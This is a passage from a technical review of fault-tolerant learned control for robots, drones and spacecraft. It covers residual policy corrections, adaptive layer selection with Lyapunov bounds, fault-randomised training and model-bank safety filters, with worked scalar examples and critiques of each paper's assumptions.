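where k grows at the rate x². As k increases, N swings between positive and negative values of increasing size until one of them stabilizes the system.

This works in theory for either sign of b, but the controller may push the wrong way first. If b is positive and k starts at zero, N does not become negative until k reaches π², or about 9.9, and by then the deviation may be large. Because the method can push the wrong way by design, it could recreate the Citation's reversed-elevator problem on an aircraft. The method also assumes that the actuator can deliver any gain the formula requires.

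In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow corrections in both directions. If the frozen policy commands 0.5, their correction can move the command anywhere between −1 and 1. On a simulated robot hand turning a cube, this raised the success rate after a fault from 87.7% to 91.3%. But they had trained the correction on the same six types of fault used in the test, none of which reversed a joint.

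On the physical hand, the researchers injected faults through software and measured how fast the cube turned. Average rotation speed fell by 13% with the correction and by 17% with the healthy policy alone. This is weak evidence of better fault tolerance, because the corrected hand already turned the cube faster before the fault and the researchers did not measure successes or drops.

### Selecting one layer of a network

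Taheri and colleagues also keep a trusted controller and add a correction, but their trusted controller comes from a mathematical model instead of reinforcement learning. They assume that the spacecraft follows

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)Λu + d.

Here f describes how the system moves by itself, and g describes how the controls act on it. The entries of Λ give each actuator's remaining effectiveness, from just above 0 to 1, and d is an outside disturbance. The designers know f and g but not Λ or d.

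The correction network learns from simulated faults by supervised learning. If a wheel has half its normal effectiveness, for example, the right correction doubles the command. The Citation's hybrid policies added new trainable layers to a frozen network, whereas Taheri and colleagues choose one of the existing layers to train.

To choose the layer, they simulate a fault that was not in the training data. They add small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time, run the whole control loop, and average the tracking error over many such changes. The layer's average causal effect is this average minus the error with the original weights. They pick the layer with the lowest value, whose random changes reduced the error most or increased it least.

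This score may overlook the most useful layer. The random changes average to zero, so if raising a weight reduces the error by as much as lowering it increases the error, the two effects cancel and the score is zero. The adaptive law could still greatly reduce the error by moving that weight in the right direction. For small changes, the score mostly measures the curvature of the error with respect to the weights rather than its slope.

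During flight, the selected weights W follow the adaptive law

Ẇ = Γδzᵀ − γW.

The vector z is the layer's input, and δ is the tracking error passed backwards through the network to work out how the layer should change. Γ sets the learning rate, and γ pulls the weights towards zero. The F-15 used a similar learning rule, but its weights started at zero, while these contain trained behaviour. If the error stays near zero for long enough, the pull erases that behaviour. Pulling the weights towards their trained values instead would avoid this.

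### Lyapunov functions and ultimate bounds

Taheri and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to prove that the error stays bounded. Such a function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum measured from its lowest point. If it always decreases while the system is away from the target, the system must approach the target.

For the scalar system, V = x² is suitable. Each step multiplies V by 0.25 on the healthy machine. With b = 0.1, the factor is 1.08, so V grows and cannot prove stability.

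A machine under persistent disturbances cannot settle exactly at zero. If a gust d(t) of size up to D pushes the healthy system at every step, then x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t), and x eventually stays within about 2D of zero. Engineers call this uniform ultimate boundedness, which means that the state enters and stays in a region whose size does not depend on where the state started.

The region may still be too large to be safe. With b = 0.3 the factor is 0.92, so the bound is D/0.08 = 12.5D. Both machines are uniformly ultimately bounded, but the damaged one may deviate more than six times as far.

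*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple bound on the error of a program that estimates disturbances on a drone. The error eventually falls to about R/λ, where R is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change and λ is the speed of the estimator. A sudden fault briefly changes the disturbance faster than any fixed R, so the error can jump before it shrinks again.

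### The proof and its assumptions

A version with one state and one adjustable weight w shows how the spacecraft proof works. Let e be the tracking error, w* the ideal weight, and ε the part of the fault's effect that no weight can cancel. The error and the weight change as

ė = −Ke + (w* − w)z + ε

ẇ = Γez − γw.

The Lyapunov function combines the tracking error with the error in the weight:

V = e²/2 + (w − w*)²/(2Γ).

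Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives

V̇ = −Ke² + eε − (γ/Γ)(w − w*)w.

The terms with z have cancelled, which is the reason for multiplying the error by the layer's input in the learning rule. Standard inequalities then give

V̇ ≤ −αV + σ,

where α is the smaller of K and γ, and σ = ε²/(2K) + γw*²/(2Γ), with ε at its largest. V must fall whenever it is above σ/α, so the tracking error eventually stays within about √(2σ/α).

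For K = 2, γ = 0.1, Γ = 10, w* = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.39. It would still be 0.32 if ε were zero, because the pull towards zero keeps the weight from settling at its ideal value.

The full proof follows the same steps, but changing an inner layer affects the output nonlinearly, so the troublesome terms cancel only approximately and leave a remainder that grows with the weight error. Taheri and colleagues assume that this remainder stays below a constant. The assumption is partly circular, because it would follow if the tracking and weight errors were bounded, which is what they want to prove. The result is more convincing when the weights start close to their ideal values.

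They also assume that some fixed setting of the chosen layer can cancel the fault almost completely. But the control lost to a weak actuator grows with the command, while the network's output has a limit, so after a large enough disturbance there may be no setting that is sufficient. A new fault also changes the ideal weights, so V can jump and convergence has to start again.

### Four reaction wheels

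Taheri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft one way by accelerating the other way. Each wheel could deliver at most 0.14 newton-metres of torque. The spacecraft had to rock by about 3 degrees in roll and pitch every 10 seconds while turning slowly in yaw.

Wheel 3 lost half its effectiveness from 10 to 25 seconds, and wheel 2 lost three-quarters from 20 to 50 seconds. The causal score had selected the fourth of the network's six layers. Adapting that layer gave a smaller tracking error than adapting the first or fifth layer, or leaving the network unchanged.

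This supports their choice among the layers shown, but they do not show the error when the last layer or the whole network adapts, which are the usual alternatives. Adapting the whole network is practical on at least some real machines. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) adapted every layer on a real quadrotor in strong wind, and their controller outperformed other adaptive controllers by 19% to 39%.

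The theorem also ignores the wheels' torque limit. The rocking motion needs only about 0.02 newton-metres around each of the two axes, and wheel 2 could still deliver about 0.035 after its fault, so the manoeuvre itself left torque in reserve. If a wheel reached its limit, the adaptive law would have the saturation problem that Dydek and colleagues designed their X-15 controller to avoid. Raguse and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulation, where a safety filter overrode a learned correction and the correction's parameters grew until they reached their limits, unless the controller excluded the filter's effect from the error.

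In a final test, Taheri and colleagues gave the model-based controller estimates of the faults. Tracking improved with an estimated loss of 40% for wheel 3, where the true loss was 50%, but worsened with an estimate of 45% for wheel 2, where the true loss was 75%.

Under their second theorem, an estimate reduces the error bound if the estimation error, divided by the smallest estimated effectiveness, is less than the largest true loss. Wheel 2 meets this condition, since 0.30/0.55 = 0.55 is below 0.75, yet tracking got worse. This can happen because the estimate reduces only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error can still rise beneath that limit.

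### Faults that break each guarantee

Clipping the correction limits the controller's output regardless of what the machine does, so this limit holds under almost any fault. The spacecraft theorem bounds the machine's tracking error, so whether that bound holds depends on how the fault changes the machine.

| Unanticipated fault | Clipped correction on a frozen policy | Adapting one layer |
|---|---|---|
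| Weak actuator | The limit holds, but the robot may still fall | Covered if the layer can cancel the loss and the actuators have torque to spare |
| Dead actuator | The limit holds, but may leave too little help from other joints | Not covered, because every actuator must keep some effectiveness |
| Reversed actuator | The limit holds, but the gate can block helpful corrections and pass harmful ones | Not covered, because effectiveness must be positive |
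| Structural damage | The limit holds, but the healthy gait may be impossible | Covered only if the damage acts like a bounded disturbance that the actuators can cancel |
| Faulty sensor | The limit holds, but the controller learns from false errors | Not covered, because the proof uses the true tracking error |

Losing a reaction wheel breaks the theorem's assumptions but does not make recovery impossible. In the simulated arrangement, the remaining three wheels can still turn the spacecraft about every axis. A controller could recover by redistributing torque among them, but the theorem does not show that adapting one layer would achieve this.

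## Training for faults before deployment

Most of the controllers described so far learned something new after the fault, when mistakes were most dangerous. Engineers can instead train one policy beforehand to cope with thousands of different simulated faults, a method called fault randomisation. The policy's weights stay fixed once the machine is in use.

A fixed policy can still respond differently to different faults if its input includes recent history. Suppose the scalar system was at x = 1 and the policy applied u = −0.6. A next deviation of 0.5 means b = 1, 0.92 means b = 0.3, and 1.04 means b = 0.1. A network given both deviations and the action can infer b and use the gain it learned for that value. Deng and colleagues, whose robot-hand correction also infers faults from recent history, consider their method closest to passive fault-tolerant control.

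The inference is quick because training included no other explanations. A policy trained only on weak actuators can respond without first needing excitation to distinguish a weak actuator from a less stable machine. It responds to a deviation of 1.04 as if b = 0.1, whether or not that is the actual value.

### What the critic sees and the actor must infer

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, to keep walking when a motor suddenly loses power. They argue that small robots can often recover with fast corrective steps, but a heavy robot's motors have too little spare strength to do this.

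During training, the critic receives exact data from the simulator, including the robot's true velocity, the motor torques, which feet are touching the ground, and a list of 12 ones and zeros that marks each joint as healthy or faulty. The real robot doesn't need this data because the critic only evaluates actions during training. The actor, the network that becomes the policy, receives noisy joint angles, foot positions, the body's tilt and rotation, its own previous action, and the height of the ground around each foot, but no fault label.

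One encoder network compresses the critic's information into 32 numbers, r. Another has to produce similar numbers, r̂, from the actor's last three observations, which span 40 milliseconds. Training minimises

L = L_PPO + λ·mean[(r̂ − r)²],

where L_PPO is the ordinary loss of proximal policy optimisation and λ sets the weight of the second term. The actor therefore learns to recognise the signs of a fault, such as a joint that does not reach its commanded angle, without having to name the fault.

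Adding a second observation brought the largest improvement, and further history added little. This fits the scalar example, where one step of change reveals b. But a complete loss of power is easy to notice, and a slight weakness might take longer to distinguish from sensor noise.

In every training episode, a random joint weakens at a random moment. At first, the joint keeps 25% of its torque. The simulator lowers this by 1.25 percentage points each time the robot follows its commands well enough without falling, so a joint loses all its torque after 20 successes. The earlier *Saving the Limping* (2022) trained a quadruped for locked joints with a related teacher-student scheme but, for safety, tested only forward walking.

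### Learning when to step

Besides 12 joint targets, Kyon's policy outputs a number a that sets the gait frequency in cycles per second:

ν = 1.25 + 1.25a.

An output of 0.2, for example, gives 1.5 cycles per second. The frequency determines when each foot should touch the ground, and the robot earns a reward for matching that timing. Faulty legs are exempt, so the policy can drag a damaged leg, lift it or use whatever movement it has left.

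Gravina and colleagues compared this policy with one that had no frequency output, on a simulated robot that lost its front-left knee motor on flat ground. Under both policies, the robot switched to walking on three legs. With the frequency output, its steps were longer and more regular, and its healthy joints accelerated less. The policy raised the frequency when only one foot was on the ground and lowered it when two were, which shortened the least stable part of each cycle. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the frequency output, because the other policy was also trained with a different reward for foot contact.

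### Kyon's tests in simulation and on flat ground

In the main simulated test, 1,024 robots walked on the training terrain, which had steps up to 12 cm high. Each robot lost power in a random joint after 5 seconds and had to keep walking for another 20. The full method came closest to the performance of a policy that had access to the fault list and no sensor noise. Removing either the history or the second loss term made it worse. Knee faults were generally the hardest.

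The researchers then moved the policy to a second simulator that ran the real robot's communication software. There, the robot climbed stairs with unfamiliar dimensions and crossed ramps of up to 13 degrees. It often walked on three legs when a knee failed, but after a hip fault it could still use the affected leg to help with balance.

The real Kyon robot kept walking on flat ground after losing power in its rear-left knee. It had no system for measuring terrain, so the researchers set the policy's terrain inputs to zero. They created the fault by reducing the motor's torque in software, as they had in training. Gravina and colleagues give no success rate for the real robot, so the test shows that the policy can work on hardware but not how reliably. Some of the terrain in these tests was new to the policy, but it had already trained on this type of fault.

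### Estimating the strength of each joint

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives the policy one number per joint, between 0 and 1. A value of 0.6 means that 60% of the commanded action takes effect, whereas Kyon's 32 numbers have no individual meaning. *CAPABLE* likewise bases its corrections to a frozen policy on an estimate of what each actuator can still do.

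A network called HealthNet makes the estimates from the last 10 steps of observations and actions. During training, the simulator sets each joint's true value and weakens the joint's actions accordingly, so HealthNet can learn by comparing its estimates with the true values. After deployment the true values are unknown, and the policy has to rely on the estimates.

All the tests were in simulation. The table shows average returns for the first three tasks and the success rate for the last.

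| Task with weakened joints | Trained without faults | Trained on faults, no estimate | Trained on faults, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2 quadruped, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie biped, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Fault randomisation alone helped surprisingly little. But removing HealthNet also took away the 10-step history it used, so the comparison does not show that explicit strength estimates are better than the unlabelled numbers Kyon uses. The controller does benefit from knowing which joint is weak, since performance fell to 82% of the full method's when the researchers replaced the separate estimates with one number for overall severity.

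The Go2 and Cassie results may also apply less to broken motors than they seem to. On these robots, the simulated fault reduces the movement commanded by the policy, not the motor's torque. At a value of zero, the joint still holds its default angle with full force, whereas Kyon's dead motor lets the joint swing freely, which is closer to how a burnt-out motor would behave.

### When the estimate is wrong

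A wrong estimate carries the same risk as a wrong diagnosis, though Zhang and colleagues did not test the policy with deliberately wrong estimates. Suppose a policy for the scalar system uses the best gain for its estimate of b. If the machine is healthy but the estimate is 0.1, the gain of 2.12 gives a factor of −1.02, which makes the machine unstable. An estimate of 0.3 would be harmless, with a factor of 0.08.

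The policy trains with HealthNet's estimates instead of the true values, which gives it some protection against the errors HealthNet makes in simulation. Faults that the simulator never produced could cause other errors. HealthNet can represent poor movement only as weakness, so a jammed joint or a heavy load might look like a weak motor. Like a detector based on prediction errors, HealthNet also has little evidence about an idle joint.

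The policy with estimates outperformed the one trained without faults in 94% of the fault conditions on Go2, 84% on Cassie and 82% on the arm. Zhang and colleagues do not say how often wrong estimates explain the remaining cases.

A wrong diagnosis can have a more abrupt effect if it selects a separate controller. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained four specialist controllers for the Go2, one for each condition: a healthy robot, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. A fault detector picks which one to use. In simulation, the specialists earned more reward than a single network, especially when both hind legs had failed and the robot had to drag its body. A real Go2 crossed rocky ground on three legs and moved over flat ground using only its front legs.

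If the detector picks the wrong specialist, however, the robot might drag itself along even though its legs are healthy. Turrisi and colleagues report no error rate for the detector. They also warn that each specialist learns only from its own kind of fault. They used about 4,096 simulated robots for each of their four classes. Covering a healthy robot, every single-joint fault and every two-joint fault would take 79 classes, or about 324,000 simulated robots at the same rate.

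### Preparing a model that learns quickly

Engineers can also train a controller in advance to learn from less data after a fault. In meta-learning, they train a network's starting weights so that a small update from new data improves it as much as possible. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a model that predicts a robot's movement.

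At every time step, their program adjusts the starting weights θ to fit the last M steps better:

θ′ = θ − ψ∇E(θ),

where E is the prediction error over those steps and ψ is the step size. Training chooses θ and, in some versions, ψ so that the adjusted model predicts the next K steps well. A planner then uses the adjusted model to choose an action.

In the scalar system, if E is half the squared prediction error, one update changes the estimate b̂ to

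b̂′ = b̂ + ψu²(b − b̂).

With u = −0.6, a step size of 2.78 gives the correct estimate in one update, while a step size of 0.1 covers less than 4% of the distance. But if x is 2 instead of 1, the action doubles and the larger step moves the estimate four times as far as it should, from 1 to −1.8 instead of 0.3, which gives it the wrong sign. A fast update may therefore work only for movements like those in training. Nagabandi and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over several steps and returning to θ before each new update, so a bad update does not become the starting point for the next.

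A meta-learned model for a small six-legged robot was trained on about 30 minutes of real movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf), with all the robot's legs intact. After the robot lost a leg, it followed its path much better with this model than with an ordinary model, even one that was also updated online. On the training surfaces, adaptation made little difference.

### Policy libraries and controller blending

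Another way to prepare for learning is to build a library of policies, similar to the hexapod's map of gaits. Ahmed, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) tested one in *Complementary Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Control*, using the simulated aircraft fuel system from their earlier work. The controller opens and closes valves on six tanks to keep the aircraft balanced.

After a fault, the controller keeps using its old policy for a while and records the results. The program uses these records to briefly train each policy in its library, giving more weight to actions that policy would likely have taken. It then combines the resulting updates into a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. Afterwards it can add the new policy to the library, which keeps the policies that differ most from one another.

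After a random fault, the controller learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning when its library held three policies trained on faults in tanks 1, 3 and 5. It only matched ordinary reinforcement learning when the library was empty. The records give little reliable information about actions that the old policy rarely took, and a severe fault may require those actions.

*Performance-Weighed Policy Sampling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a ranking of the stored policies by their expected return on the damaged system, and learning starts from the highest-ranked ones. In one test, policies trained with a reversed force ranked highly because the new fault required the opposite behaviour. The ranking helps only if the library already contains a policy suited to the new fault.

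In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Trajectory Following with Unknown Faults*, Sohége and Provan prepared two conventional controllers for a simulated quadcopter, one normal and one more aggressive. They used reinforcement learning to choose how to mix the controllers' outputs, with a table of only 50 entries, one for each combination of five ranges of path error and ten mixtures. After 100 to 250 practice runs, the quadcopter strayed 63% to 75% less from its path than with its original controller.

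The faults were "unknown" only in a limited sense. The same rotor weakened at the same point on the track in every run, and the quadcopter recovered fully before the next one. The test faults changed rotor speed by 4%, 6% or 7%, and the practice faults had reached the same limits. In a real emergency, a controller cannot practice on the fault beforehand. Mixing two controllers that push in the same direction also cannot compensate for a reversed control.

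### Faults beyond the trained range

The main advantage of training for faults in advance is that the machine does not have to experiment while it is damaged. Kyon's policy relies on 40 milliseconds of ordinary walking, while the Citation's controller needed at least 20 seconds of test movements. The network's weights also stay fixed in flight, so no update can go wrong and engineers can test the same network that will later run.

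The main objection is that nobody knows how the policy will behave outside the range it trained on. Suppose a policy for the scalar system trained with values of b between 0.3 and 1, and b falls to 0.1. Training doesn't determine which gain the policy will use there. If it keeps the gain it learned for 0.3, each step multiplies a deviation by 0.998, so the deviation takes about 350 steps to halve. If it extrapolates to the best gain, the deviation halves in about six steps.

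The clearest measurements outside the trained range come from a small drone. In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly between waypoints with one rotor weakened by up to 50%. An encoder turns recent flight data into six numbers that describe the drone's condition, and the policy takes these as input while its weights stay fixed. A comparison policy trained on the same faults but had no encoder. In simulation, both policies completed nearly all of the courses with the rotor weakened by up to 45%. At 60%, beyond the training range, the policy with the encoder completed more than 70% of the courses, compared with 31% for the one without it.

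The real drone also completed its courses with about 70% less thrust from one rotor. This was close to the most it could lose and still hover level, however well it was trained. At full power, the healthy drone's rotors could lift 3.5 times its weight, so each used about 29% of its maximum thrust to hover. If the weak rotor also lost 70% at full power, it had 30% of its maximum thrust left.

The researchers created the fault by fitting a smaller propeller, so it was present from the start of the flight. A sudden fault in mid-air could be harder to adapt to, because the encoder ignores the order of its data. If the drone stores as many records as it did in training, it would still hold some from before the fault for about 2.6 seconds afterward.

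Training on a much wider range of robots can help a policy cope with kinds of damage that were not in its training. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots, using about 500 times the computing power needed to train a policy for a single robot. The LocoFormer policy's memory can cover about the last 18 seconds. When the researchers locked a knee on a real quadruped, it tipped forwards but was walking on three legs within 2 to 3 seconds. After they removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then began to move forwards with large swings of its thighs.

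These recoveries suggest that a prepared policy may still need to explore. The policy's weights stayed the same, but the robot still had to try movements that failed. In another test, a quadruped standing on two legs fell on its first attempt and walked stably only on its third, using its memory of the earlier attempts.

The table shows how far each test went beyond the training. One row comes from *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), which combined expert policies for several amputations into a single policy. In all three physical damage tests, the robot moved further forward with the combined policy than with its original one.

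| Machine | Training | Test fault | Was the fault absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyon | Power loss in any one joint | Power loss in one joint | No |
| Robots with joint-strength estimates | Weakened joints | Weakened joints | No |
| Go2 with four specialists | Failed front leg, hind leg or both hind legs | The same failures | No |
| Quadcopter with blended controllers | Changes of up to 7% in one rotor's speed | Changes of 4% to 7% in the same rotor's speed | No |
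| Fuel system | Faults in tanks 1, 3 and 5 | Random faults | Partly |
| Modular quadruped | Loss of one, two or four limbs | Partly cut leg, two missing legs, or one module left | Partly |
| Waypoint drone | Thrust losses of 10% to 50% | Losses of 60% and about 70% | Only the severity |
| Simulated robots with a meta-learned model | Some joints or legs disabled | A different joint or leg disabled | Only the location |
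| Six-legged robot with a meta-learned model | Three surfaces, all legs intact | Missing leg | Yes |
| Quadruped with long memory | Varied bodies, without locked or missing legs | Locked knee or missing lower legs | Yes |

The two machines that coped with an entirely new kind of fault were walking robots that could survive a fall. The drone faced only a more severe version of a fault it had trained for, so its success is much weaker evidence that a prepared policy could save an aircraft from unforeseen damage.

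## Safety filters when the fault has changed the dynamics

No training can cover every fault, so engineers often place a safety filter between the policy and the actuators to alter any action that a model predicts would break a limit. In principle, this lets them run a policy they do not fully trust, even one that is still learning. But a fault that changes the dynamics makes the filter's model wrong at the same time as it makes the policy unreliable.

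### Average costs and limits at every step

Constrained reinforcement learning builds safety into the training by adding a cost to the reward. The cost might be 1 for every step outside a limit and 0 otherwise. The policy then has to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs and d is the allowance. The Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it otherwise.

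A limit on the average guarantees little about any single emergency. If d = 1, a policy can stay in bounds for 99 runs, spend 100 steps out of bounds in the next, and still satisfy the limit. Also, λ rises only after the policy has broken the limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted violations during simulated online learning. The Lagrangian method averaged 99 violations on a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), compared with 74 for reinforcement learning with no safety method. On a quadrotor, the figures were about 263,000 and 2,400.

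A hard limit requires the machine to stay within bounds at every step, including while it learns. This is the relevant kind of limit when the first violation could destroy the machine.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a hard limit into a test of each action. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the limit, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a limit of |x| ≤ 2 in the scalar system, h(x) = 2 − |x|. An action passes the test if

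h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x(t)),

where α is between 0 and 1. The machine can then use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step, so h never becomes negative. With α = 1, the next state only has to be within the limit. A smaller α makes the machine slow down earlier.

The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state within the limit has at least one available action that passes. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

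minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to the test and the actuator's limits.

If the policy's action passes, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that does pass.

Suppose |u| ≤ 1, the machine is healthy (b = 1) and x = 1.9. Without control, the next state would be 2.09. If an exploring policy outputs u = +0.5, the filter with α = 1 changes it to −0.09, which makes the next state exactly 2. With α = 0.5, the next state may be at most 1.95, so the filter changes u to −0.14.

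### The same filter on a damaged machine

If a fault has reduced b to 0.1 and the filter still assumes b = 1, it permits the same action of −0.09. The real machine moves to 2.081, which exceeds the limit.

Giving the filter the correct b delays the violation by only one step. The filter applies u = −0.9, which brings x to 2, but from there even u = −1 leads to 2.1. Full braking from the start also fails, giving 1.99 and then 2.089. The recoverable set extends only to |x| = 10b, which is 1 here, so x = 1.9 was already beyond recovery. For the damaged machine, 2 − |x| is no longer a control barrier function, because some states within the limit have no safe action. The limit of 2 remains enforceable only if b is at least 0.2.

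The machine's state when the fault occurs may therefore matter more than the filter. If detection takes 20 steps and the old policy acts in the meantime, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.19, so it must start below 0.46 to end inside the recoverable set. To survive this fault, a designer would have to keep the healthy machine within a quarter of its permitted range at all times, which restricts normal operation much as passive fault tolerance does.

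A filter can at least report how close it is to the actuator's limit. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) describes a filter that compares the control needed to stay safe with the control the actuator can deliver. The difference is the reserve. In the scalar example with b = 0.1 and a control limit of 1, the filter needs 0.9 at x = 1.9, which leaves a reserve of 0.1. At x = 2 it needs 2, so the reserve is −1. In the paper's simulated test, the filter kept the system safe under 16 combinations of model errors, but the smallest reserve was 0.007 newton-metres out of a limit of 1.18, so losing less than 1% of the torque limit would have used it up.

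### Checking that the machine can still stop

The barrier test checks only one step ahead, so it accepted u = −0.9 even though the next step had no safe action. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) adds a test of recoverability. Before the robot acts, the filter simulates a braking manoeuvre and checks that the robot could complete it without a collision and finish in a state where it can remain safe.

The test robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 that walks between obstacles. Its policy chooses forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second. A laser scanner measures distances in 120 directions, and the filter checks each direction at 20 moments during braking, which makes 2,400 conditions. A smooth approximation of the minimum combines these into one condition. The approximation is never higher than the true minimum, so its error is on the cautious side. A short formula then gives the smallest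 change to the command that satisfies this condition, and the whole calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds instead of 31.

The table shows success rates in three simulated layouts that differ more and more from the training maps.

| Safety method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| Barrier test on the current state | 69% | 48% | 34% |
| Braking test, solved by optimisation | 99% | 75% | 67% |
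| Braking test, solved by formula (SAFTER) | 99% | 89% | 61% |

Both versions of the braking test beat the ordinary barrier test, so most of the benefit comes from testing recoverability, while the formula mainly saves time. On a real Go2, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials in one layout and 23 of 30 in another, compared with 19 and 5 for the best competing methods.

SAFTER still failed in 39% of runs in the hardest simulated layout. Cinun and Hu's proof covers a simplified model under continuous control, whereas the policy sets its speeds only ten times a second. They also varied only the obstacles, not the robot. Their braking simulation assumes that the robot slows down as commanded, so if a weak leg lengthened the stopping distance, the simulation would underestimate it. A recoverability test needs a correct model at least as much as a one-step test does, because it uses the model to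 predict further ahead.

### LBA-CBF and the choice of window

AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, address the outdated model directly. Their filter holds a large bank of models, each with different values for quantities such as wind, drag and payload. At every step it scores each model j by its squared prediction errors over the last W steps:

E_j = Σ (measured state − state predicted by model j)².

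The filter keeps every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the lowest. It then changes the proposed action just enough to pass the barrier test under all of those models. With η = 0 it uses only the model that fits best. With a very large η it uses the whole bank and becomes a worst-case filter.

To see how the window works, suppose a bank of three models for the scalar system has W = 5, every action has size 0.6, there is no noise, and b suddenly drops from 1 to 0.1.

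| Steps since the fault | Score for b = 1 | Score for b = 0.3 | Score for b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.07 | 0 |

The correct model does not have the lowest score until the fifth step, when the last measurement from before the fault leaves the window. From the second step to the fourth, the best fit is b = 0.3, a value b never had, because the window mixes data from before and after the fault. A tolerance of 0.2 includes the correct model from the third step.

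A shorter window drops data from before the fault sooner, but it makes the scores more sensitive to noise. With W = 1, a single bad measurement can determine which model the filter uses. With W = 50, the correct model would need 26 steps to score better than b = 1, and under the old policy the deviation would almost triple in that time.

When an actuator is idle, all the models get nearly the same score. If η is above zero, the filter keeps many of them, which is sensible because the data have not ruled out a weak actuator. If η = 0, the filter still has to pick one model.

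### What the LBA-CBF proof assumes

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the machine stays within its limits if four conditions hold at every step. The bank must contain a model that, for every available action, predicts an outcome at least as bad as the real one. The tolerance must be large enough to keep that model, and some action must pass the test under all the models kept. The fourth condition applies to machines on which an action affects the limit only after several steps, such as a drone that has to tilt before it can move sideways. The change in dynamics must not itself break any of the intermediate safety conditions on these machines, but a sudden fault could.

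The requirement for a pessimistic model is stricter than it looks. Suppose the true b is 0.2 and the bank contains only 0.1 and 1. At x = 1.8, the model with b = 0.1 is too pessimistic about braking but too optimistic about actions in the wrong direction. It would allow u = +0.2, which takes the real machine to 2.02. The model with b = 1 has the opposite errors. Neither model meets the requirement alone, but a filter that enforces the safety constraint under both is safe, because the next state is linear in b and so its extremes occur at the ends of the range. The proof therefore does not cover some banks that would work.

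Nobody can calculate the necessary tolerance in advance because it depends on the unknown dynamics. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose their tolerance by experiment and used η = 0 in all the hardware tests. The proof covers those tests only if the best-fitting model was always conservative enough.

### Results in simulation and on hardware

In the main simulation, a quadrotor descended through five gates, each with an 84 cm gap between obstacles. The sideways wind reversed three times without warning. An unknown payload added 30% to the mass, so the same thrust produced 23% less acceleration, much like a mild loss of control effectiveness. The bank held 11,341 models, none of which exactly matched the true conditions. The window covered 0.1 seconds. Each filter started from the same 26 positions.

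| Filter | Runs without a violation | Runs that also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with a shrinking uncertainty margin | 88% | 88% |
| Adaptive, L1 method | 69% | 62% |
| Adaptive, disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Worst-case | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or payload | 46% | 0% |

The comparison favours LBA-CBF in that its bank included the payload, while the three adaptive filters could represent only an extra force and not a change in the effect of the thrust. Part of the result therefore comes from having the right kind of change in the bank, which engineers cannot ensure for an unanticipated fault. All the collisions under the adaptive filters followed moments when no action passed the test and the program applied the policy's original command. LBA-CBF's program had the same weakness but completed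 every run.

Raising the tolerance η from 0 to 0.05 increased caution, as expected. Over a larger set of courses, the median closest distance to an obstacle rose from 16.7 cm to 26.7 cm.

The researchers also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, past an obstacle while a fan blew it sideways. LBA-CBF, now with 250,000 models and a window of three steps, kept the drone within its limit in all eight flights. With a fixed model, the same filter let the drone exceed the limit in six of eight. In another test, the drone hovered safely both while carrying a swinging payload and after the researchers cut the rope. A miniature race car on slippery plastic tyres completed six laps with the method but crashed with a fixed model.

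These tests show that such a filter can adapt within a fraction of a second on real machines. The changes were in wind, payload and tyre grip, which the researchers had already covered with models in the bank. A lost rotor or a bent arm might produce dynamics that no model in the bank resembles. One model would still have the lowest score, so the filter would need a separate check on whether that model fits well enough.

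### Worst-case filters and shrinking uncertainty

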